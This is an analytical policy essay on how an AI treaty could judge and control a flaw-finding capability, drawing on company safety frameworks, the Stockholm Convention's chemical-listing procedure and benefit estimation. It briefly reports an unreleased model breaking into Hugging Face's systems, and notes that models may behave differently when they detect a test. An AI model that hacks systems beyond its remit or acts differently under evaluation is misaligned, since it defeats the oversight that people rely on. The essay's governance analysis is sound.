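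If the baseline is what rivals will soon release, it rests on a forecast that can help cause the release it predicts. If three companies each expect the other two to launch a flaw-finding model by spring, each can claim that holding back would change nothing, and all three launch. A company that can't control its rivals may have to reason this way, but a treaty's members have less excuse because they can bind all three companies at once. Members should count expected releases only from developers the treaty can't reach, such as those in states that haven't joined.

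### How small additions accumulate

The annual risk in this example doubled, from 1% to 2%, without anyone breaking a rule. Ten developers released one model each. Each compared its model with those already on the market and found that it added 0.1 percentage points of risk, which stayed below the 0.2-point threshold. Together they added a full point, five times the treaty's limit for a single model. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such attack rises from about 10% to about 18%.

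Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". In practice, models would not all add the same amount of risk. If two models are similar, a criminal who has one may gain nothing from the other. Models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone. If the danger is that a model escapes human control, every additional model is another chance for that to happen. Adding a second model with the same 1% chance as the first could roughly double the total risk.

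One remedy is a *fixed baseline date*. If evaluators compare every release with the world before the first model, the total is 0.1 points after one release, 0.2 after two and 0.3 after three, which crosses the threshold. The third release's developer will complain, with some justification, that the first two contributed just as much, so the resulting controls should cover all three. A fixed date also becomes harder to use over time. By 2035 it may be hard to find testers who can work as people did in 2021, and an ability that every laptop has will still count as new. Members can move the date, but they should have to vote on it after seeing an estimate of how much added risk they would be accepting as normal.

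A *cumulative cap* limits the sum directly. With a cap of 0.5 points, five models that each add 0.1 use up the allowance, and the sixth has to wait. This targets what members care about, but nobody can measure risk that finely. If evaluators can't tell an addition of 0.1 from one of 0.05, they can't tell whether it takes five models or ten to fill the cap. A first-come cap also encourages developers to race for a share of it. Withdrawing a closed model frees some of the allowance, but an open-weight model uses its share permanently.

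Members can avoid dividing the risk among developers if they list the capability instead of the model. They then compare a world where AI offers flaw-finding at a given level with one where no AI does. In the example, the difference is a full point, so the capability goes on the list, and all ten models fall under the same entry.

OpenAI's own framework does something like this. The company uses the "net new" comparison to help decide whether to track a category at all. After that, the Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes only what a model can do, so a competitor's release can't bring a model back below it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, uses nearly the same description for its highest tier of cyber risk. But for biological and chemical weapons, both documents compare the help a model gives beginners with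 the help available from the tools of 2021.

Listing a capability also has drawbacks. The entry will cover some models that add no risk on their own, and a state that opposes a listing could try to split the capability into narrower ones. If members voted separately on finding flaws in hospital software, banking software and power stations, each might stay under the threshold. Members still need a baseline for the comparison.

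For the listing decision, a broadly defined capability and a fixed date seem to be the most workable combination. When choosing a control, members could use the realistic baseline, which is what attackers would still have under the treaty. If downloadable models already have the whole capability, a ban on closed models may achieve very little, but that doesn't make the capability harmless.

### What companies do when a rival releases first

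Several AI companies have written rules for a related decision, whether to keep their safeguards when a competitor has released a similar capability with weaker ones. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, finds that company frameworks share many methods but differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds, how often developers run evaluations and how large a safety margin they leave. A treaty committee therefore couldn't simply compare one company's finding with another's.

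Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems and the company concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level.

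Anthropic has gone further in making its promises depend on competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. By 2025, the policy said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, states that the company cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

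The policy attaches duties to that argument. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must:

- compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors;
- explain how the comparison affected its decision;
- describe any benefits of continuing;
- report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

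Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. The ability to find flaws doesn't by itself trigger either promise, because "highly capable" refers to models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

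Google DeepMind's clearest wording is in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, which Williams and colleagues quote. The company could adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security, or if it judged that the benefits of releasing the weights outweighed the risks. The second condition is a balancing test, although it appears in the same passage as a marginal-risk rule. Google DeepMind replaced this version in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, describes it as an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

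Meta's test, in the February 2025 framework that Williams and colleagues examined, is the hardest to meet for anyone trying to show that a model is dangerous. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because an attacker who lost one could use the other. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

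Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause the week the company published it. Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as a generally sensible method, but they doubt that companies can safely use competitors as the baseline. A company would have to establish that a rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully add to the total risk. Companies struggle to make such assessments even for their own products. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections while still determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

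Even an accurate comparison may not justify weaker safeguards. Criminals may not know about the dangerous rival model, or may find it hard to switch to. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of users, so a second careless product adds to the damage even if it is no worse than the first. And if every company may weaken its safeguards to match the least careful one, a single company can lower the standard for the whole industry. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's slows that decline, but the standard still depends on the least careful developer.

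European transport regulators use baselines in the opposite way. They apply a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

A treaty could remove much of the companies' justification, since its purpose is to get rivals to accept controls together. Some governments may still want a clause that lets them relax a control when a non-member releases the same capability. If drafters include one, independent evaluators should verify the release and its safeguards, and members should vote on the change. The clause should affect only the control, because a reckless release by another country is not evidence that the capability has become less dangerous.

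### Why a treaty still needs a baseline

These problems do not justify judging capabilities without any comparison. A model that explains what a password is, or summarises a published security warning, gives an attacker some help, but so does a search engine. Amazon's framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, counts help with cyberattacks only if it materially exceeds what public research and existing tools such as internet search provide. Without such a rule, a treaty would list abilities that give an attacker no more help than a search engine does.

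A fixed baseline date excludes abilities that earlier tools already provided, without letting each new AI release raise the baseline for the next. With a 2021 baseline, an ability that only reproduces search engine results does not qualify, because search engines already existed. Cheap, autonomous exploitation of flaws across many well-protected systems qualifies because it did not exist in 2021, no matter how many companies now sell it.

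If members count harm at the margin, they should count benefits at the margin too. The NTIA discussed the two together in 2024, under the heading "An Approach to Analysis of Marginal Risks and Benefits". If a developer argues that its flaw-finding model adds no risk because criminals already have equivalent tools, it can't also claim the full value of every flaw the model repairs, because defenders could have used those tools to make the same repairs.

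## Evaluating benefits after the hazard finding: the Stockholm Convention procedure

The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living tissue and travel far from where people made or used them. Governments adopted it in 2001 with twelve chemicals on its lists, and it now has 186 members. Its procedure for adding a chemical is largely sequential. A committee of scientists first decides whether the chemical is dangerous enough for international control, and only then considers what control would cost. The conference of the parties uses both sets of evidence to make the final decision.

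The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee has 31 members, all experts nominated by governments. It meets every year, while the conference normally meets every two years.

### Seven steps from nomination to listing

The Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) reproduces the treaty's text. Under Article 8, a chemical goes through seven steps.

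1. *Nomination.* Any member can propose a chemical. The secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, checks only that the proposal contains the required information.
2. *Screening.* The committee applies the criteria in Annex D, which cover persistence, build-up in living things, long-distance transport and adverse effects.
3. *Risk profile.* The committee gathers the evidence described in Annex E, including where the chemical comes from, how toxic it is and how people and wildlife come into contact with it. Members and observers can send technical comments on a draft.
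4. *Harm finding.* The committee decides whether the chemical's spread is likely to cause significant harm to health or the environment, "such that global action is warranted".
5. *Risk management evaluation.* After a positive finding, the committee asks for the information in Annex F, on the social and economic effects of possible controls.
6. *Recommendation.* The committee uses the risk profile and the risk management evaluation to recommend whether the conference should consider listing the chemical, and in which annex.
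7. *Decision.* The conference decides whether to list the chemical and specifies the controls. Annex A is for elimination, Annex B for restriction, and Annex C for chemicals that form unintentionally.

Several screening criteria can be met either by passing a numerical threshold or by other evidence. A chemical counts as persistent if more than half of it remains in water after two months, or in soil after six, but a member can also present other evidence that it lasts long enough to matter. The threshold makes easy cases quick to settle, and the alternative means that a dangerous chemical can still be reviewed if it narrowly misses the threshold.

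Under Article 8, the committee cannot stop a proposal at the harm finding just because full scientific certainty is lacking. If the committee rejects a proposal twice, a member can take it to the conference, which must base its decision on the same screening criteria or risk profile. The article provides no similar appeal against a finding that a chemical is dangerous, so a state that depends on the chemical has to wait for the final decision.

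### Where benefits first count

The rules for nomination and screening don't call for information about a chemical's benefits. Annex E lists "uses", but as part of the information on sources, alongside production and releases. At that step, a farm that sprays a pesticide counts as a place where the pesticide enters the environment, and the value of its harvest is irrelevant.

The committee first considers benefits at step five, under Annex F. It asks what would happen under each possible control, from better management to elimination, including the effects on health, farming and the economy. It also asks whether alternatives exist, what they cost, how well they work, what risks they carry and whether people can get them. It doesn't ask for the chemical's total value. A pesticide may protect a crop worth a billion dollars, but a ban costs farmers almost nothing if a safer product does the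 same job at the same price.

This evidence can lead the conference to choose restriction over elimination, as it has for DDT, which some countries still use against malaria. It can also support a *specific exemption*, which lets members that register for it continue a named use, normally for five years. And it can prevent a listing, because the committee's recommendation takes account of Annex F and the conference decides "whether to list". Governments could agree that a chemical is dangerous, a finding that excludes economic arguments, and still leave it off the list because of its value.

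### Why the order matters

Suppose farmers use a pesticide on twenty crops. On each crop it earns them $5 million a year and does $4 million of harm to other people. For fifteen of the crops, a harmless substitute would work just as well. Under a simple balancing test, the total benefit of $100 million exceeds the harm of $80 million, so the pesticide stays off the list and all the harm continues.

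Under a sequential procedure, the pesticide goes on the list because it does serious harm, and its users then ask for exemptions. If users get exemptions only for the five crops with no substitute, the harm falls to $20 million and farmers lose only the cost of switching.

A more careful balancing test could reach the same result by examining each crop. But members would need twenty sets of figures before they could list anything, and any missing figures would be a reason to wait. If a harm finding leads to a control by default, the users who want an exemption have to supply the missing figures. This is sensible because they usually know the most about how they use the chemical.

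A separate harm finding also helps countries with few toxicologists, which can rely on it when writing domestic law even if the conference later grants generous exemptions. Because the harm finding comes first, the committee needs to study the economics only of chemicals that meet the harm test.

If economic evidence counts only at the fifth of seven steps, companies have little reason to submit it earlier, and some will submit it too late. A government that expects a ban can still present an economic objection as a scientific one.

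### Twenty-two recommendations, twenty-two listings

By October 2025, the committee had recommended 22 chemicals or groups of chemicals, and the conference had listed all of them, in addition to the original twelve. The count comes from *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025), a report by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental negotiations. The 22 include three listed in May 2025, and the total has not changed since because the next conference is due in 2027.

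This is good evidence that governments can consider benefits after a harm finding and still list dangerous chemicals. It is weaker evidence of whether they accept the committee's advice on controls, because a chemical counts as listed however many exemptions it has. The count also leaves out chemicals still under review, and some reviews have been slow.

| Chemical | Passed screening | Recommended | Listed |
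|---|---|---|---|
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2006 | 2016 | 2017 |
| Methoxychlor | 2019 | January 2022 | May 2023 |
| UV-328 | January 2021 | September 2022 | May 2023 |
| Chlorpyrifos | January 2022 | September 2024 | May 2025 |
| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins | January 2022 | September 2024 | May 2025 |

Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, spent ten years under review before the committee recommended listing them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) attributes this partly to their widespread use. A chemical with many uses takes longer to study, so the delay doesn't prove that anyone was protecting an industry. Still, decisions may take longest for the chemicals most widely used in commerce, even when their economic value is officially irrelevant to the finding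 of harm.

The meeting schedule also affects how long a listing takes. In September 2022, the committee postponed its decision on chlorpyrifos, a pesticide, because some members questioned how severe its effects were. It adopted the risk profile a year later. The postponement probably didn't change the date of the listing, because there was no conference between May 2023 and April 2025. At another point in the cycle, a delay of one committee meeting could postpone a listing by two years.

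### The 2025 conference

Governments met in Geneva in April and May 2025 to consider three recommendations. Two of these, for chlorpyrifos and medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, drew many requests for exemptions. Discussion of the third, for a group of fluorinated chemicals that repel water and grease, went fairly quickly, though this group also received exemptions, mainly for replacement parts.

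For chlorpyrifos, members ruled out a general exemption for farming and negotiated over particular combinations of crop and pest. Many then asked for more exemptions, citing food security and a lack of alternatives that had worked under their own conditions. The final decision lists chlorpyrifos in Annex A, for elimination, with exemptions for various crop-pest combinations, locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks, and the protection of wood in building foundations from borers and termites. Some delegates objected that the committee had already reviewed exemptions, and that governments were avoiding its scrutiny by taking new requests straight to the conference.

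Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins make plastics flexible and durable, and manufacturers put them in products from window frames to ammunition. Members first reopened the committee's definition of the chemicals the entry would cover. The talks ran well into the second week. By then many countries' specialists had gone home, and few of the remaining delegates fully understood the technical details.

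The exemptions for these paraffins include conveyor belts in underground coal mines, cables in medical devices, and flexible PVC for construction outside indoor living spaces. Some last until 2041, including those for ammunition paint and for certain coatings on space and defence equipment. An exemption for rubber and plastic in replacement parts ends in 2041 or at the end of the product's service life, whichever comes first. At the closing session, the EU asked members to stop introducing exemptions that the committee hadn't reviewed. One observer recalled that the EU had itself asked for defence-related exemptions for the paraffins.

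UV-328, a filter that protects plastics from ultraviolet light, was already on the list, having been added in 2023. During the review, the airline industry had assured the committee that it was switching to alternatives in sealant tape and adhesives. After the listing, UV-328 turned up in nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries. The aircraft contained eight or nine grams each, at most about 36 kilograms in total, but countries awaiting delivery risked breaking the treaty.

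Ethiopia proposed a new exemption, and for the first time the conference reopened a listing to add one. The exemption covers only use, expires by the end of 2030, and requires annual reports from members that rely on it. A linked decision "strongly urges" governments not to add exemptions by amendment once the committee and the conference have considered a chemical. Delegates worried that companies would otherwise skip the review and ask for special treatment years later. But the decision does not prohibit such amendments, so a future conference could reopen another listing in the same way.

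### Did the exemptions save the listings or weaken them?

The exemptions may have made the listings possible. Governments that feared for their harvests might have opposed a chlorpyrifos ban without exceptions, and any use outside the exemptions now has to end. The evidence is firmer for UV-328, because several members had opted out of the entire listing before the conference added the aircraft exemption, so the ban on other uses did not bind them. Refusing an exemption for a few kilograms could have left much larger quantities uncontrolled.

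The conference can also correct the committee. At the committee's meeting in autumn 2025, Joswa Aoudou, a member from Cameroon, welcomed the conference's flexibility. He said governments had presented some of the exemptions with evidence to the committee in 2024, but the committee had not taken them into account.

On the other reading, governments moved the economic bargaining from a committee that examines alternatives use by use to a conference that had neither the time nor the specialists for that work. Most of the added uses were ones the committee either hadn't known about or had reviewed and found not to need an exemption. The International Pollutants Elimination Network, a campaign group, complained that many governments had asked for exemptions "just in case". Xuezhi Xiao, a Chinese member of the committee, suggested that governments do this because they aren't sure what they will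 need. That is understandable, but it means that some exemptions are granted because governments lack evidence about their needs.

The treaty does little to discourage such requests. An American observer pointed out that governments don't have to justify their need for a specific exemption. They must submit a justification only later, when their entry in the register of exemptions comes up for review. A South African observer wanted governments to show that they had assessed several alternatives before asking for an exemption.

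We can't know what the 2025 conference would have done without exemptions, but earlier listings allow a rough comparison. In 2022, the conference listed PFHxS, another group of fluorinated chemicals, without any exemptions, as the committee had recommended. A listing therefore doesn't always require exemptions. They probably matter more when many industries still depend on a chemical and governments can't easily find out where it is.

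Both readings can be right about the same conference. An exemption fills a gap in the evidence if the committee never heard about the use, but it overrides the committee's advice if the committee considered the use and rejected it. The conference may have good reasons for overriding that advice, but it should have to give them. Drafters could require the conference to send newly discovered uses back to the committee and to publish its reasons whenever it overrides the committee. This would preserve the flexibility that helped with UV-328 while making it harder to win an exemption simply by raising a use late.

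### Why the economic evidence arrives late

Some companies withhold information, but many don't have it. A car can contain 9,000 components, and its manufacturer may know very little about the chemicals in them. Suppliers often don't provide the information until a law requires it. An Irish observer told the committee that semiconductor firms had known about the reviews of UV-328 and the flame retardant Dechlorane Plus, but had learned late, from a supplier outside the EU, that they were using these chemicals.

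An aerospace industry group called the Annex F stage "too short". Its members identify many uses of a chemical at first, but the number falls as they talk to their suppliers. More time could therefore mean fewer exemptions and better evidence for them. Several committee members suggested contacting industry during screening or the risk profile, and some favoured allowing two years for Annex F in difficult cases.

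In October 2025, the committee set up a working group to redesign the form for collecting Annex F information and find better ways to reach industry. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, a preview of the September 2026 meeting, lists this work on the agenda.

A treaty's secretariat could collect economic evidence early without letting it influence the harm finding. It could start asking about uses and alternatives as soon as a proposal passes screening, and withhold the answers from the scientific committee until the committee has made its finding. Some of that work would be wasted if the proposal then failed, but waiting can also be wasteful, as the reopening of UV-328 showed.

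### How an economic dispute can enter the harm finding

In 2025, the committee also disagreed over whether brominated dioxins warranted global action, although several members had expected a simple discussion. These chemicals form unintentionally when people burn waste or process certain plastics, and most of the controls would be the same as for the chlorinated dioxins the treaty already lists.

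Because the chemicals had no market, few people had a reason to study them. Members from China and India argued that there was too little evidence, especially on whether the dioxins cause harm after travelling long distances. Fifteen members supported adopting the risk profile while collecting more information. The committee has settled earlier disagreements by majority vote, as with the pesticide endosulfan, but this time it put off the decision for a year. According to BRS Conventions' *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), the experts agreed that the dioxins met all the criteria for persistent organic pollutants, but did not agree that global controls were warranted.

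Xiao also argued that monitoring the dioxins would be very costly and add little benefit. Article 8 gives economic arguments like this no role until after the harm finding. Some participants suspected that the real dispute was over the next step, because one way to reduce these dioxins is to regulate the brominated flame retardants in plastics. Their suspicion isn't proof, and the evidence did have gaps. But a demand for better evidence has the same effect whether it comes from scientific caution or concern for an industry.

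The committee usually assesses persistence, build-up, transport and toxicity separately, then infers that a chemical with all four properties will do harm far from its source. The objectors wanted more direct evidence of that link. One member could recall only one chemical for which the committee had ever had such evidence. If the committee starts to require it, most future nominations could fail for reasons that the treaty's drafters tried to exclude. Clear standards of proof would make such a demand easier to judge.

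The postponement leaves the 2027 conference with no new chemicals to consider, for the first time since 2009. The committee's September 2026 agenda included the dioxins again, along with two newly nominated flame retardants widely used in plastics, one proposed by Norway and the other by the EU. Manufacturers have used the EU's candidate to replace flame retardants that the convention already bans. Annex F covers the risks of alternatives because a ban achieves little if users switch to something equally harmful.

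### Taking a flaw-finding capability through the procedure

A member that nominated autonomous flaw-finding would have to specify a level of performance. For *screening*, the treaty could set a minimum success rate against a range of well-defended systems. Like Annex D, it should accept other evidence, such as a real attack, because models may behave differently when they detect a test. A criterion for long-distance transport would exclude almost nothing, since people in other countries can reach any model on the internet.

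The *risk profile* would estimate the capability's marginal risk against a fixed baseline date. An AI committee would need a different rule on uses from Annex E, which treats every use of a chemical as a possible source of pollution. The committee would also have to count the attacks that defensive uses prevent, so harm and benefit would be harder to keep separate than they are for chemicals.

After a harm finding, the committee would compare the possible controls and consider alternatives to the capability. Human testers, older scanning programs or a model that reports flaws without writing attacks might do much of what defenders need. If so, a strict control on the full capability would hinder defenders less than the capability's usefulness suggests.

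Drafters could close the gap that Article 8 leaves between the harm finding and the final listing decision by listing a capability automatically once harm is found, with a duty to report. The conference would then vote only on stricter controls.

The most obvious obstacle is that the procedure is slow. UV-328 had the fastest review in the table and still took more than two years from screening to listing. If open-weight developers were six months behind the leading closed models, anyone could have downloaded a model with the capability long before a vote, and even the committee's yearly meetings would be too far apart.

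Article 3 of the Stockholm Convention requires members that already assess new pesticides and industrial chemicals to regulate them with the aim of keeping new persistent organic pollutants out of use. These members don't have to wait for the conference to list each one. An AI treaty could similarly require national regulators to apply its screening criteria to new models before release. It could also allow provisional controls during a review. These would take effect before anyone had estimated their cost, so they should expire quickly unless the committee finds harm.

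Access to evidence would also differ. Independent scientists can collect soil or water and measure a pesticide in it, but only the developer can test an unreleased model unless it gives others access. The treaty would need to give evaluators access once a member nominates a capability. It would also need stricter confidentiality rules than the Stockholm Convention, whose members may not treat information on health and safety as confidential. Publishing exactly how a model breaks into a power station could help someone do it.

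An AI committee might, however, have better evidence about benefits than its chemical counterpart. The developer of a closed model can record who uses it to find flaws and what they do with the results, whereas a chemical company can't track every product that contains UV-328. The treaty could require a summary of those records before the committee evaluates controls, though nobody has complete records once a model's weights are public.

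Chemical entries can also be hard to define, so chemicals and AI capabilities may differ less in this respect than it first appears. The brominated dioxins could in theory include up to 4,200 variants. For three groups of fluorinated chemicals, the committee maintains open-ended lists of examples. The legal duty comes from the definition in the treaty, and the examples help regulators apply it. An AI treaty could define a capability, with a similar list of models known to have it. Models would have to be retested, however, because they can gain abilities after release through further training or new tools, while a chemical's structure stays the same.

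Exemptions for AI would also carry a different danger from exemptions for chemicals. The aircraft exemption allows a small, roughly known amount of UV-328 to remain in use. The Stockholm Convention also leaves laboratory-scale research outside its bans, presumably because small quantities do little harm. But a single research copy of a model contains the whole capability, and a thief could duplicate it without limit. Drafters who want to protect the scientific value of a listed AI capability would have to attach security conditions to even the smallest research exemption.

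## Estimating the benefit that a control would forgo

The *forgone benefit* of a control is the value that people lose because of it. A capability may be worth billions of dollars a year while people lose very little from a control on it, because most users keep their access or have another way to do the work. Members choosing between controls need a separate estimate for each one, which they can't get from the total value of the technology.

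### From total value to forgone benefit

The first step in estimating the forgone benefit is to specify the control, including who must comply, when it begins and when members will review it. A reporting duty takes a little of developers' staff time, whereas a ban denies the benefit to everyone who would have used the capability. If an industry's estimate doesn't specify a control, the industry has probably assumed a ban.

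The next step is to isolate the benefit that depends on the listed capability. If a model earns $20 billion a year, that total includes revenue from customers who use it to translate letters, and they would lose nothing under a control that affects only flaw-finding. Revenue also includes the cost of chips, electricity and staff that could be used for something else, and it leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price. For example, a hospital that pays $50,000 for an AI security test instead of $200,000 for consultants saves $150,000, which isn't in the developer's accounts.

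Some controls can't restrict the listed capability without affecting others. If a developer can comply only by withdrawing the whole model, or by retraining it in a way that makes it worse at programming, the estimate should include those losses too.

The experts then subtract the benefits that would continue under the control. Approved users would keep working under licence, and others would turn to alternatives, including models that the treaty doesn't cover. Experts should subtract only the work that people would get done in these ways. For example, forty skilled testers can't replace a model that checks the networks of ten thousand hospitals. Licensing also causes losses, such as the months an applicant spends waiting for approval.

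The remaining benefit may be lost for good or only delayed, and confusing the two can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose a two-year control holds up a benefit worth $1 billion a year, which then arrives in full and continues indefinitely. With a discount rate of 3% (the yearly rate at which economists mark down later benefits), the two missing years cost about $1.9 billion. If an analyst assumes that the benefit is lost forever, the estimated loss at the same rate is $33 billion, about seventeen times as much.

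Part of a delayed benefit may never arrive, since a hospital can't undo a break-in by repairing the software flaw afterwards. Even a short delay could destroy most of the benefit of finding flaws, if its main value to defenders is a head start over attackers who will soon have the same tools. Experts therefore have to judge how much of each benefit would be lost to a delay.

People estimating the benefit should also record who receives each part of it, to avoid counting any part twice. If a bank pays a security firm $1 million for tests that save it $3 million, the bank gains $2 million and the firm gains its profit. Adding the firm's revenue to the bank's savings would give a total of $4 million, which is too high because that revenue is the bank's cost. Adding a rise in the firm's share price would count its profit again, because share prices reflect expected profits.

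Prevented attacks are especially easy to count twice because marginal risk already accounts for them. If a ban would take the capability away from defenders, the resulting attacks can count as extra risk or as forgone benefit, but not both.

Finally, the experts state how uncertain the figure is and which assumption affects it most. One expert may think an open-weight model will give users the same capability within six months, while another expects it to take three years. Averaging their figures would hide this disagreement, which further testing of open models might settle.

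### Removing a dangerous skill: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Isolating the benefit would be easy if developers could remove a dangerous skill from a model without affecting anything else. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had found the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

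Moonshot then ran an internal test in which models had to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks. The version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new training therefore raised the score by about 57 points, and the removals lowered it by less than ten.

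The released model's other scores were good. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports "consistent gains in every domain" over Kimi K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of programming agents, the model scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

| Moonshot's own tests | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro without the removals | K3.1 Pro as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | 33.3% | 90.5% | 81.0% |
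| Long programming projects | 55.95% | – | 61.2% |
| False claims on difficult prompts (lower is better) | 23.4% | – | 8.3% |

An estimate of forgone benefit would need the two missing figures. Maier describes a comparison with and without the removals, but only for the skill of exploiting flaws. The gains over Kimi K3 show that a developer can remove security data and still improve a model, but those gains come largely from much more training. If the removals lowered ordinary programming skill by a few points, the extra training would hide the loss.

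The removals also seem to have left most of the danger in place. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the released model on three simulated networks built for practising attacks. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that Kimi did about as well as a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot had not tried to eliminate the model's skill at cyberattacks. According to Maier, it wanted to avoid advancing what AI can do in such attacks, and it argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

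A treaty that required this kind of data removal would achieve little, though it might also forgo little benefit. To remove more of the skill, a developer would probably have to cut into the programming data that the skill comes with, and ordinary users would start to notice. Members could ask developers to run ordinary tests on a model with and without the removals. Moonshot already had both versions, so it could have filled the blanks in its table with little extra work.

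### When the useful finding is the attack: HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Cryptographers designed it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most of the schemes now in use. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

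Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing fees. One researcher, not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave it occasional guidance. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times less. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK now needs keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of its appeal.

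In this case, nobody could have kept the benefit and removed the danger, because the useful finding was the attack on HAWK itself. The finding did no harm because nobody was using HAWK yet, and because Anthropic told the designers in June and did not publish until July. The same skill could do immediate damage if a criminal used it against a method that banks already rely on.

The forgone benefit would therefore have depended almost entirely on the choice of control. A licensing system that approved Anthropic or university cryptographers would have lost very little. A rule that removed the skill from every model would have lost the finding, at least until a human made it. Human reviewers do find such flaws, sometimes late in the process. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier round of standard-setting, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. But a delay could have been harmful, because designers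 can withdraw a cryptographic scheme before anyone uses it, but once it is adopted, a newly discovered flaw forces every user to replace the scheme.

Drafters can't rely on data removal for capabilities like this one, but they can separate uses by controlling who has access, which systems those people may examine, and whom they must tell about a flaw before publishing it.

### Estimates for the whole economy

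Governments considering a control will also hear much larger figures for what AI as a whole could add to the economy, and these vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a low estimate by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which output is 4% higher by 2040. Thinking Aides' *The Compounding Fail* cites a high one from another paper by Jones, in which automating cognitive labour might raise GDP by roughly 50% over a decade. If both are additions to ordinary growth, the low estimate is about 0.3 percentage points a year and the high one about 4.

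Much of the gap between the low and high estimates depends on *weak links*, the tasks that delay everything else. A firm whose programmers work ten times faster still has to wait for its lawyers, its suppliers and the building inspector. The low estimate assumes that these bottlenecks ease slowly, as they did in earlier waves of automation. The high estimate assumes that AI has taken over cognitive work, which would remove many of them.

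Economists and their critics disagree about how much AI will raise economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects only a modest effect on economic growth in the medium term. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts much faster growth than their main scenarios show.

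Even if that dispute were settled, members still wouldn't know how much economic benefit they would lose by controlling flaw-finding. The estimates compare a world with AI to a world without it, but people would keep nearly all of AI under the control. Members also can't scale the total down by flaw-finding's share of AI use. If that share is 1%, a ban could eliminate much less than 1% of AI's economic gains, or much more.

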